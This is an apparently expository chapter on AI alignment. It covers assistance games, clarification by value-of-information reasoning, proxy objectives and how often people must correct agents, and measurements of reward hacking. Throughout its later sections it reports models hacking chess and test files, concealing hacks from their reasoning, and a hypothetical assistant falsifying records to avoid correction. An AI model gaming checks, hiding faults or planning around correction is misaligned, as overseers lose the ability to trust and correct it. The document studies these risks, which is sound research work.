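To choose an action, the assistant runs a tree search. Each simulation starts from the present and picks an assistant action, favouring those with high estimated value and those that the policy head recommends but the search has rarely tried. It then draws a likely human action from the human-action head and works out the resulting state. It estimates the reward by averaging over the possible plans:

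$$\hat R(h, a^H, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} \hat p(\theta \mid h')\, R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $h'$ is the history with the two new actions added, and $\hat p$ is the goal head's prediction. When a simulation reaches a new situation, the value head estimates the remaining reward, and the search uses the total reward to update its estimates of the earlier actions. The goal head makes a new prediction at every step of a simulation, so the search can account for what the assistant will have learned by then. The pie robot needs the same ability in order to work out that making dough first is useful.

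Training the goal head requires comparing its predictions with the true plan. The simulator can supply that plan during training, although the assistant never sees it while playing. Developers would find it much harder to get true plans from real users. The head also tended to overfit to recent houses, so the researchers penalized it for moving far from its earlier predictions. In a smaller test, removing that penalty lowered the assistant's share of the building from 25 to 18 percent. Without the network's memory of earlier steps, the assistant contributed nothing measurable.

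With the same simulated partner as PPO, AssistanceZero built 27 percent of the house and reduced the partner's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when its policy head acted without search after training, so its advantage over PPO did not come from extra computation during play.

With the search off, however, the assistant no longer calculates its choice from the goal head's probabilities. It follows a policy that learned to imitate such calculations, and that policy might not weigh several possible goals in a situation unlike those in training. The theory of assistance games describes how an assistant should behave once people are using it, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained network will reason that way.

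### A simulated partner who plays like a person

Training takes far more sessions than people could play, so the assistant needs a simulated partner. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 sessions in which five people built houses. In half the sessions the builder worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player who could not see the plan helped. They then compared eight models of human play.

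Two of the models pursued the reward almost optimally. They predicted real people's moves very badly and finished nearly the whole house in ten minutes, whereas people completed 80 percent in that time. Three others imitated the recordings. They predicted individual moves well, but their small errors accumulated, and the one trained on all 18 sessions completed only 41 percent in ten minutes. The last three combined imitation with tree search to steer the imitated moves towards better ones. The version trained on all the recordings completed 75 percent in ten minutes and predicted moves almost as well as pure imitation.

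The assistants trained with the two near-optimal partners were the least helpful to the other simulated partners. One of the two near-optimal partners approximated the erratic human of the off-switch game, who is more likely to choose better actions. This model of human choice is convenient for proofs, but here it represented people poorly and produced a poor assistant.

### How much it helped

Laidlaw and colleagues used the best human model as the partner to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants that copied common commercial methods. The autocomplete assistant trained on 10,000 simulated sessions with the plan hidden. It predicted the person's next action and took that action itself when confident, much as the coding tool GitHub Copilot completes a line of code. The fine-tuned assistant was trained further to imitate the experienced player's recorded help, using the best of 540 combinations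 of training settings.

| Assistant | Partner's actions | House completed | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Autocomplete | 240 | 89.8% | 2.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built houses from the test set. After a practice round, each person built the same house four times: alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied, and participants didn't know which assistant they were working with. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave AssistanceZero 3.1, the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. AssistanceZero had trained only with a simulated partner, so its success with real people is the strongest evidence that the human model was good enough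 for this task.

The large gap between the two AI assistants is harder to interpret because the fine-tuned assistant had only nine sessions of expert help to imitate, while AssistanceZero could practise in simulation for as long as the researchers chose to train it. The comparison shows that practice with a good simulated partner can make up for a shortage of demonstrations, but not how much of the gain came from tracking uncertainty about the goal.

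### Learning from one broken block

In one case, the assistant built the walls of a house too tall. The person broke one of the extra blocks, and the assistant then broke the others. Study participants noticed this ability and were impressed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the goal head can produce this behaviour. Suppose it gives an 80 percent probability that each position in the top row of a wall should hold stone. Placing a stone there is worth $2 \times 0.8 - 1 = 0.6$, so the assistant builds the row. The person then breaks one of the stones. People who can see the plan seldom break a correct block, so the probability for that position falls. Walls in the training houses are usually level, so the probability for the neighbouring positions falls too. If it drops to 10 percent, breaking each remaining stone is worth $1 - 2 \times 0.1 = 0.8$, and the assistant takes them down.

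The researchers didn't program a rule for corrections, but the assistant extended the correction from one block to the whole row within the session. Accepting it also didn't lower the assistant's reward, because the person raised the reward they shared by breaking the block.

The assistant's inference could also be wrong. Someone who breaks a block to make a window might see the assistant remove a row they wanted to keep. They could put a block back, and the assistant would treat that as further evidence. Mistakes in Minecraft take a few moves to undo and do no lasting harm, so an assistant can safely learn from them this way.

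### What the experiment did not test

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained by RLHF, so their results don't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. They explain that developers usually apply RLHF to a single agent, and that the second player makes the standard methods hard to use. For chatbots, raters compare different versions of one reply, and the equivalent in Minecraft would be to compare single actions. But more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is unclear whether moving left is more helpful than moving up. The researchers also note that fine-tuning alone often performs nearly as well as RLHF in language models.

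The difficulty with single actions may be avoidable. Christiano and colleagues had raters compare short clips of behaviour, and raters could similarly watch two minutes of building and choose the more helpful assistant. The human partner would behave differently in each clip, which would make the judgments noisier. The experiment still seems possible, and it would test the main claim for assistance games more directly than a comparison with fine-tuning.

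The game also suited the assistant's assumptions. The test houses were new to it, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, so its predictions about walls and roofs were roughly right. Its human model was based on only five people, four of whom had played Minecraft before. Suppose a user wanted to build a ruin with holes in the walls. The goal head can represent any arrangement of blocks, so the ruin is a possible goal for this assistant, unlike the missing goal for Carey's faulty agent. But the network was trained only on intact houses, so it might keep filling the holes however often the user reopened them.

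The assistant had no reason to resist correction in this game. It had no off switch, and the shared reward went up whenever the person removed a wrong block. According to the theory, an agent may override people when it is confident and thinks they are mistaken, but here only the person could see the plan. The experiment shows that an assistance-game agent can learn from corrections in a complicated task, but it doesn't test whether the agent would accept a correction it had good reason to doubt.

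### From blocks to conversations

Laidlaw and colleagues outline how a developer could train a language model in the same way. The user's and assistant's messages would be the actions. The hidden goals would come from a large collection of task descriptions, covering things people might want done. A second language model would play the user, perhaps after further training on real conversations. At the end of each conversation, a third model would read the task description and judge whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, the goal could be a set of tests the code must pass.

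The assistant would then have to keep track of several goals over a long conversation, so asking a question could be useful. Fooling the simulated user would not help, because the judge is given the real task. In the programming version, hiding some of the tests from the user would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user hadn't noticed.

However, the judge is itself a proxy, and it stays fixed unless the developer updates it. If $J(y,\theta)$ is the judge's score for a response $y$ when the task is $\theta$, the assistant maximizes

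$$\sum_\theta P(\theta \mid h)\, J(y, \theta).$$

The user's messages can change the probabilities $P(\theta \mid h)$ but not $J$. The user can therefore correct a misunderstanding of the task in the next message, but only the developer can correct an error in the judge's standard for doing the task well, as with a frozen reward model.

Errors in the judge could also weaken the assistant's reason to listen to the user. Suppose the user of a fitness assistant is equally likely to want to run ten kilometres or to recover from an injury. A plan that suits the user's goal scores 0.9 and a plan for the other goal scores 0.3, so guessing scores 0.6 on average. Asking leads to the right plan but carries a penalty of 0.05, for a net score of 0.85. Now suppose the judge gives a vague but persuasive plan 0.8 whichever goal the user has. Asking is still the better choice. But if the assistant learns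 wording during training that raises the vague plan's score to 0.88, it will give that plan without asking. As it gets better at writing plans that score well whatever the user's goal, it has less to gain from finding out what the goal is.

The recipe would still improve on ordinary user ratings in some ways. The judge sees the whole conversation and a description of what the user wanted, and unlike a user, it doesn't enjoy flattery. A programming assistant scored by tests has even less opportunity to raise its score through persuasion, although tests can omit things that matter, and METR found that models have modified them to raise their scores. Laidlaw and colleagues claim only that their recipe would reduce the incentive for deception. It deals with uncertainty about which task the user has in mind, but the developer must still decide what a good result is and notice when the judge gets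 it wrong.

### Asking when the answer is worth the trouble

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies assistance games to conversations without training a new model. Its method, REVOIR, uses an existing language model to propose several possible meanings of a user's request and weigh how well each fits the conversation. It then simulates the user's possible answers to a clarifying question and estimates how good its response would be after each one. It asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the user's effort in reading and answering it.

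Suppose an assistant is 70 percent sure which of two fitness plans a user wants. The right plan is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Acting immediately is worth 0.7 on average, and asking first is worth $1 - c$, where $c$ is the value lost by asking. The assistant should ask if $c$ is below 0.3. If the user can correct a wrong plan afterwards at a loss of $k$, acting first is worth $0.7 + 0.3(1-k) = 1 - 0.3k$, and asking is better only if $c$ is less than $0.3k$. When correcting the plan is as easy as answering the question, the assistant should act and let the user object. If the wrong plan also does harm of size $L$ before the user can stop it, asking is better whenever $c$ is less than $0.3(k+L)$.

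Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions and on household cooking tasks, where simulated users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. In the cooking tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences when it had examples of other users' preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, REVOIR did about as well as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

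On the factual questions, the researchers also tried asking whatever would most reduce uncertainty about the user's intention. This gave similar accuracy but took more questions, because some uncertainty doesn't affect the response. When users could correct an answer afterwards, REVOIR asked fewer questions and needed fewer clarifications in total, including the corrections. The total rose with every other method. Ordinary reasoning models did not make this calculation well. GPT-5.4-mini rarely asked for clarification at higher reasoning effort, and seems to have used the extra reasoning to compose an answer.

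To tell such questions from the evasive ones Composer learned to ask, a developer could check whether the agent's behaviour depends on the user's reply.

The test users were all language models, although human annotators agreed with the simulated users' decisions to accept or reject an answer in 72 of 89 cases. On the factual questions, REVOIR also used a language model to score its candidate responses, so it depends on a judge much as the training recipe does. It compares only a few candidates at a time, which gives it far fewer chances to exploit the judge's errors than a long training run would. It also looks only one step ahead. In the cooking tasks, it had to ask all its questions before starting work, so it could not make the dough first and ask about the filling later.

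### Guarantees and their assumptions

There is no proof that AssistanceZero will find a good strategy. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives such a proof for a simpler game that a human and an assistant play over many rounds. In each round, the human has a preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. Both then receive the same reward. They start with no common language, so they have to learn what each human action should mean.

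The researchers give efficient algorithms for both players. Over $T$ rounds, the players earn at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned, minus a shortfall that grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. The average shortfall per round shrinks over time, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the players agree on a code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, and halving the average takes about four times as many rounds. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

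These guarantees require the human to follow an algorithm too. The assistant must also receive the true reward after every round, which is much more information than AssistanceZero receives during play. With real users, the closest substitute would probably be a rating, which flattery can raise. The preferences may change from round to round, but they can't depend on what the assistant did earlier. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an assistant that gradually persuades its user to want something easier, and learning provably has fundamental limits when preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

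Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove a stronger guarantee for their robot that expects to be taught. In games where the human can signal any goal with one action and without penalty, their algorithm finds the best possible pair of strategies after a single round of reasoning about how each player would respond to the other. The proof applies in the limit where the human is perfectly rational and chooses actions to teach. They checked the guarantee on their two-shape block-building example, without human participants.

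The theorem can't apply to the first move in the Minecraft game. It requires each goal to have at least one action of its own, so there can't be more goals than the human has actions. Minecraft has about 20,000 actions and more than $10^{400}$ possible houses, so the assistant has to keep learning from one block after another.

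## How correction holds up as the agent becomes more capable

The Minecraft assistant worked slowly enough for a person to notice its mistakes and undo them. A more capable agent can change much more between corrections. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out how often people must revise an incomplete objective to keep benefiting from an agent that pursues it. Their result is the best formal argument for revising objectives, but its guarantee holds only if the agent lets people make the revisions.

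### When the objective leaves something out

Suppose a user has ten free hours a week and cares about exercise and seeing friends. A week with $a$ hours of exercise and $b$ hours with friends is worth $\sqrt{a} + \sqrt{b}$ to the user, so each extra hour of either adds less than the one before. The fitness assistant's reward counts only $a$. At the start, the user exercises for two hours, sees friends for five and has three hours to spare, so the week is worth 3.65. The assistant fills the spare hours with exercise, and five hours of each raises the value to 4.47, the highest possible. But the reward still rises with every hour of exercise, so the assistant begins to replace time with friends with more exercise. The value falls to 4.24 at eight hours of exercise and two with friends, and to 3.16 at ten and none, which is less than at the start.

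In the general model, a person cares about several attributes of the world that all compete for limited resources, and the agent's proxy includes only some of them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the agent eventually settles on one state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and get a higher score.

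In the fitness example the damage is limited, because time with friends can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. Increasing any attribute must eventually take more from the others than the increase is worth, and something the proxy omits must be able to get bad enough to cause a loss that large. Under these conditions, choosing different proxy attributes or a different optimization algorithm doesn't prevent the loss, as long as the proxy still leaves something out.

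Their example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. If all four are equal, each can reach 5, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement quality can raise those two to about 7.1 each, but only if the other two fall to zero, which leaves a total of 14.1. For every pair of attributes they tried as the proxy, the agent eventually did more harm than good.

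These curves look like those from the overoptimization experiments, but the cause is different. The proxies in those experiments scored unfamiliar answers inaccurately. The fitness assistant already measures exercise perfectly, so improving that measurement would not protect the user's time with friends.

### How often people have to check

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person step in at regular intervals to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the agent off. At each check, the person should choose the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the value that a small increase adds relative to the resources it uses:

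$$\text{sensitivity of attribute } i = \frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}.$$

Here $s_i$ is the level of the attribute, $U$ is the person's true utility and $C$ measures the use of resources. In the fitness example, an hour of exercise uses the same resources as an hour with friends, so the sensitivities are $1/(2\sqrt{a})$ and $1/(2\sqrt{b})$. At the start they are 0.35 for exercise and 0.22 for friends, so rewarding exercise is the right choice. At five hours of each they are equal, and the user should stop the assistant. If the assistant has already gone on to eight hours of exercise and two with friends, time with friends has the higher sensitivity, and rewarding it would move the week back towards the best split.

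As long as the sensitivities differ, there is a region around the current state in which any increase in a well-chosen proxy also increases the true value. Call the radius of that region $r$, the agent's maximum speed $\varepsilon$ and the time between checks $\delta$. The person is certain to gain if

$$\varepsilon\,\delta \le r.$$

The user therefore needs to check an agent twice as often if it moves twice as fast. The fitness example shows what happens if the user keeps to the same schedule.

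| Hours the assistant changes per week | Time until the best split | Value at a check after four weeks | Time until the user is worse off than at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 weeks | 4.24 | 15.4 weeks |
| 1 | 3 weeks | 4.45 | 7.7 weeks |
| 2 | 1.5 weeks | 3.16 | 3.9 weeks |

A monthly check works well for the two slower assistants, but the fastest one has already done all the damage it can by the time the user checks on it.

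The guarantee also requires an efficient agent, one that doesn't waste resources. The fitness assistant is efficient because it uses the spare hours before it takes time away from friends. An agent without this restriction could destroy a great deal for a tiny gain in its proxy, and the only way to rule out a loss would be to switch it off before it did anything. The person must also see the true state of the world at each check and know what matters most at that point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also require that the agent not interfere when people change its objective.

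Another approach is to forbid the agent from changing anything the proxy leaves out. An assistant that may not reduce the user's time with friends stops by itself at five hours of each, however fast it works. With this restriction, every gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, and combining the restriction with regular updates leads to the best possible state. But designers usually leave things out because they can't list everything that matters, and an agent can't easily protect things nobody has listed. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result among work on a third option, limiting how strongly an agent optimizes. This limit makes $\varepsilon$ smaller but also makes the agent less useful.

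### Planning around the fix

Developers already revise objectives by trial and error. They train an agent, observe it, and if it does the wrong thing, switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. The designers of the boat race, for example, could add checkpoints along the course or remove the targets. Byrnes calls this process "the usual agent debugging loop" and agrees that it will keep working for some time. But Byrnes doubts that the bilevel loop contains any safe reward, and also argues that trial and error will eventually fail as a way to find one.

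A capable agent that expects programmers to change its goal can prepare for that, just as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. The agent might behave well while the programmers are watching, acquire resources, or copy itself to a computer they don't control. Byrnes expects this behavior to appear suddenly, after a long period in which agents become steadily more impressive and profitable.

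The fitness assistant shows why the change might be sudden. Suppose the user would stop it at five hours of exercise, but the assistant can falsify the record of evenings spent with friends. If the deception works, exercise rises to ten hours. If the user finds out, exercise goes back to two. For an assistant that cares only about hours of exercise and has a probability $q$ of success, deception is worth $10q + 2(1-q) = 2 + 8q$. Honesty is worth 5, so deception is worth more once $q$ exceeds 37.5 percent. An assistant with a 30 percent chance of success therefore keeps an honest record, while one with a 40 percent chance falsifies it. The two differ only slightly in ability, but a developer who had tested only the first would have seen every correction work.

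Byrnes adds that a correction to the reward may come too late. An agent that plans ahead usually judges a plan by a learned estimate of its value and receives the actual reward only after carrying it out. People similarly refuse addictive drugs that their brains would reward. Some people with alcohol dependence even change their own reward to support the plan they prefer, by taking disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. If an agent carries out a plan to edit its reward function or escape its programmers' control, the reward they would have given afterwards no longer matters.

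Some agents would probably try and fail to hide their behaviour before any succeeded. These failures would be a warning, but Byrnes expects developers to treat them as ordinary bugs, train the behaviour away and congratulate themselves.

Byrnes's argument needs an agent that pursues a goal across many interactions and understands how people might change it. There is evidence that training encourages at least the understanding. In alignment tests, capability tests and games, OpenAI found that its models had begun to reason more about how people would judge or monitor them, which it calls "metagaming". *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) notes that metagaming increased during the reinforcement learning of o3, a reasoning model from 2025, and suggests this is probably because working out what the grader will score highly is a reliable way to earn a high reward under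 almost any reward function. OpenAI points out that metagaming does no harm in itself, but a model would need it to get around monitoring. It is therefore evidence that models are acquiring one of the abilities in Byrnes's argument, but much weaker evidence about whether they have a goal they would protect.

### Slow experiments and commercial pressure

Silver and Sutton see the time that physical experiments take as a natural limit on how fast an agent can improve. An agent that learns from drug trials has to wait for patients to respond, however good its designs are. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, this would keep $\varepsilon$ small and give people more time between important changes.

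The brake works only where progress depends on slow experiments. Cursor retrains its coding agent every five hours, and most of what that agent needs to learn about happens inside a computer. Slow experiments also delay the information people need to correct the agent. If a fitness programme takes six months to show its effects, the agent and the user both learn slowly, so $\varepsilon\delta$ may be no smaller than before. The brake does little against an agent that can already plan around its programmers, because such an agent can wait.

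A commenter on Byrnes's post raised a different objection, that developers will have to solve reward hacking anyway to build very capable agents. AlphaZero could train for as long as its developers liked because the rules of chess left it no way to cheat, but most useful work has no such rules. The commenter imagined a company using a million AI agents to improve AI. If the agents learn to write papers that look convincing and programs that don't work, the company's progress stops until it solves reward hacking. It could then use the same solution to make its agents safe.

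Byrnes replied that a company can avoid most of these failures with a reward button that people press only once they are sure. An agent told to earn a billion dollars would get its reward after the money had arrived and the agent's owner had checked how it was earned. The owner needs no expertise for this, just as people can tell whether an umbrella keeps them dry without knowing how to make one. The commenter objected that having people judge the work loses most of the value of automating it, but in Byrnes's example the agent does the whole project and a person judges only the result. This approach requires agents that can learn from very infrequent rewards, which Byrnes expects to exist before AI reaches human-level general intelligence.

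Byrnes compares the reward button to supplying an addictive drug in return for work. The arrangement can be profitable until the agent can seize the supply. The button also wouldn't work for AI safety research, where an agent could earn its reward with a convincing but wrong argument. Researchers in that field have disagreed for years about which arguments are right, so such a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

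The commenter answered that an agent that could seize the button but left it alone for a year would be a good reason for optimism. Byrnes agreed, but was describing an agent that cannot seize it yet. Good behaviour from that agent is a much weaker reason for optimism. Byrnes has the stronger case here. Commercial pressure gives developers more reason to fix failures that customers eventually notice, as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions, than to find out what a profitable agent would do with more power.

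Another participant in the discussion expected developers' patches to work in every case they tested and to fail in more extreme ones. A reply suggested that much then depends on when the patches fail. If they fail before AI can automate AI research, developers will have to invest in a better solution. If they last until AI is well beyond human researchers, it may be able to help with alignment before they fail. The dangerous period is in between, when agents can speed up the development of more capable AI but can't yet be trusted to make it safe.

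### Reward hacking in stronger models

Researchers first measured the effect of capability on small agents. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents of different abilities on flawed rewards in several simulated tasks. In one, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, while the true objective was a short average journey time. Agents with small neural networks let the car join. Agents with larger ones stopped it on the slip road, where it could not slow down the more numerous cars on the motorway. This raised the average speed, but the stopped car never reached its destination. In some tasks, performance on the true objective fell abruptly once agents passed a certain level of ability, so tests on weaker agents would have given no warning.

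A chess experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, is only weak evidence of the same trend in language models, because it doesn't show how often they would cheat at a task they could do honestly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) recounts that the researchers told models to win against Stockfish, a chess program the models could not beat fairly. OpenAI's o3 hacked the game in 88 percent of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board, and never won fairly. The earlier o1-preview tried to hack in 36 percent of its 123 runs.

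Some of the best models cheat least when honest success is possible. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) measured exploit rates in models that use tools, which ranged from 0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The two Claude models completed 86 and 89 percent of the tasks, compared with 80 percent for GPT-4o, which cheated in 0.9 percent. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Byrnes and the commenter both predicted that developers would soon fix the dishonesty of models like o3, so the improvement supports the view that trial and error works for now but doesn't settle their disagreement about later agents.

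A low rate of cheating can also mean that the exploits were hard to find. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes a test in which models played the word game Wordle on a computer where researchers had hidden a file containing the solution. There were six levels of difficulty, from a file that was easy to find to one that was encrypted and buried among many folders. The average rate of cheating fell with each increase in difficulty. Two of the five models, Qwen 3.6 and Kimi 2.5, cheated every time at the easiest level and never at any other. If they stopped only because they couldn't find the file, they would cheat again if they got better at searching.

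Longer tasks create more opportunities. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programs to build, from a small text parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see tests of individual features, such as each command in a database. Hidden tests then used several features together, as the written specification required. The researchers defined the reward hacking gap as

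$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each $s$ is the share of tests that the program passed.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but none had zero gap. The gap also grew with program size. The threshold for the worst tenth of runs rose by about 27 percentage points with every tenfold increase in size. The largest gap was 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000. Size explained only about a fifth of the variation, since some large programs divide neatly into parts. Giving the agents more attempts did not remove the gap, and in several settings it grew.

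Part of the gap probably comes from agents that fail without cheating. One agent clearly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that had only memorized the test inputs. But an agent that tried to make the features work together and failed would also have a gap. Zhao and colleagues count both as reward hacking, so the smaller gaps of stronger models may reflect better engineering more than greater honesty. Cheating and honest failure have the same effect on a developer who relies on the visible tests. If a new model narrows the gap by 20 points and the developer then gives it programs ten times as large, the worst cases may be no better than before.

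Together, these measurements don't show that reward hacking simply rises with capability. A stronger model can do more tasks without cheating, but it is also better at finding ways to cheat. Training can raise or lower the rate of reward hacking, and in four pairs of open models, reinforcement learning for reasoning raised it. The sudden shifts that Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found are still a reason not to extrapolate from low rates, but the newer measurements don't establish that frontier models will go through one.

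### The Gemini training accident

A falling fault rate is reassuring only if the measure still detects the fault. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty meant for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer writing about them.

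Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the total number of hacks grew in line with the suspicious features, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled, since $1.26 \times 36.4 / 11.2 \approx 4.1$.

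A developer who tracked only the reasoning would have concluded that the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty had caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones. Google cites the accident to illustrate why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

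Training reinforced answers that escaped the penalty, and silent hacks escaped it more often, so the model did not need a plan to deceive anyone. The accident is therefore weak evidence for Byrnes's scheming planner. It is good evidence for the concern about warnings, because it shows that a correction can remove the sign of a fault without fixing the fault, even when the agent does not resist.

Some models can control what they write in their reasoning better than others. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more of this control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not exist yet. Even weaker Gemini models have more of it than OpenAI's models, so the ability does not depend only on general capability. Developers have to measure it separately before they rely on a model's reasoning to judge whether a correction worked.

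### Where the pressure falls on each design

The main weakness of a frozen reward model is the long interval between the developer's training rounds. A more capable policy does more in the world before the next round, while its reward still omits whatever the raters overlooked. A misdirected penalty can also hide a fault from the people who are supposed to fix it.

The bilevel loop shortens the interval, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend for a fast agent. But it depends on ratings, which may barely change while correction would be easiest. The value of the week falls by only 0.02 when the fitness assistant takes the first hour of the user's time with friends, but by 0.84, almost two thirds of the total loss, when it takes the last. A user might not notice the early losses. The loop is also the most exposed to an agent that plans around correction, because the agent talks every day to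 the user whose feedback revises the reward.

An assistance-game agent gives the user some protection even before anyone corrects it. Suppose the assistant assigns probability $p$ to the user caring about friends as well as exercise. It then maximizes $\sqrt{a} + p\sqrt{b}$, which it does by setting $b/a = p^2$. If $p$ is 50 percent, it leaves two hours for friends, and the week is worth 4.24 to a user who cares about both. If an objection raises $p$ to 90 percent, it leaves about four and a half hours, and the value rises to 4.47. Because the assistant allows for a preference it hasn't confirmed, the time it leaves for friends does not fall to zero as it works faster.

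The protection depends on how much weight the assistant gives to that possibility. If $p$ is 10 percent, it leaves only six minutes for friends, and the week is worth 3.46, less than at the start. If $p$ is zero, the assistant behaves exactly like one with a fixed reward for exercise, and no objection can change that. Including the true goal among those the agent considers is therefore not enough if that goal starts with very little weight and the agent acts before it has learned more. Greater capability helps such an agent learn faster, but the agent also defers less as it becomes more confident, whether or not that confidence is justified.
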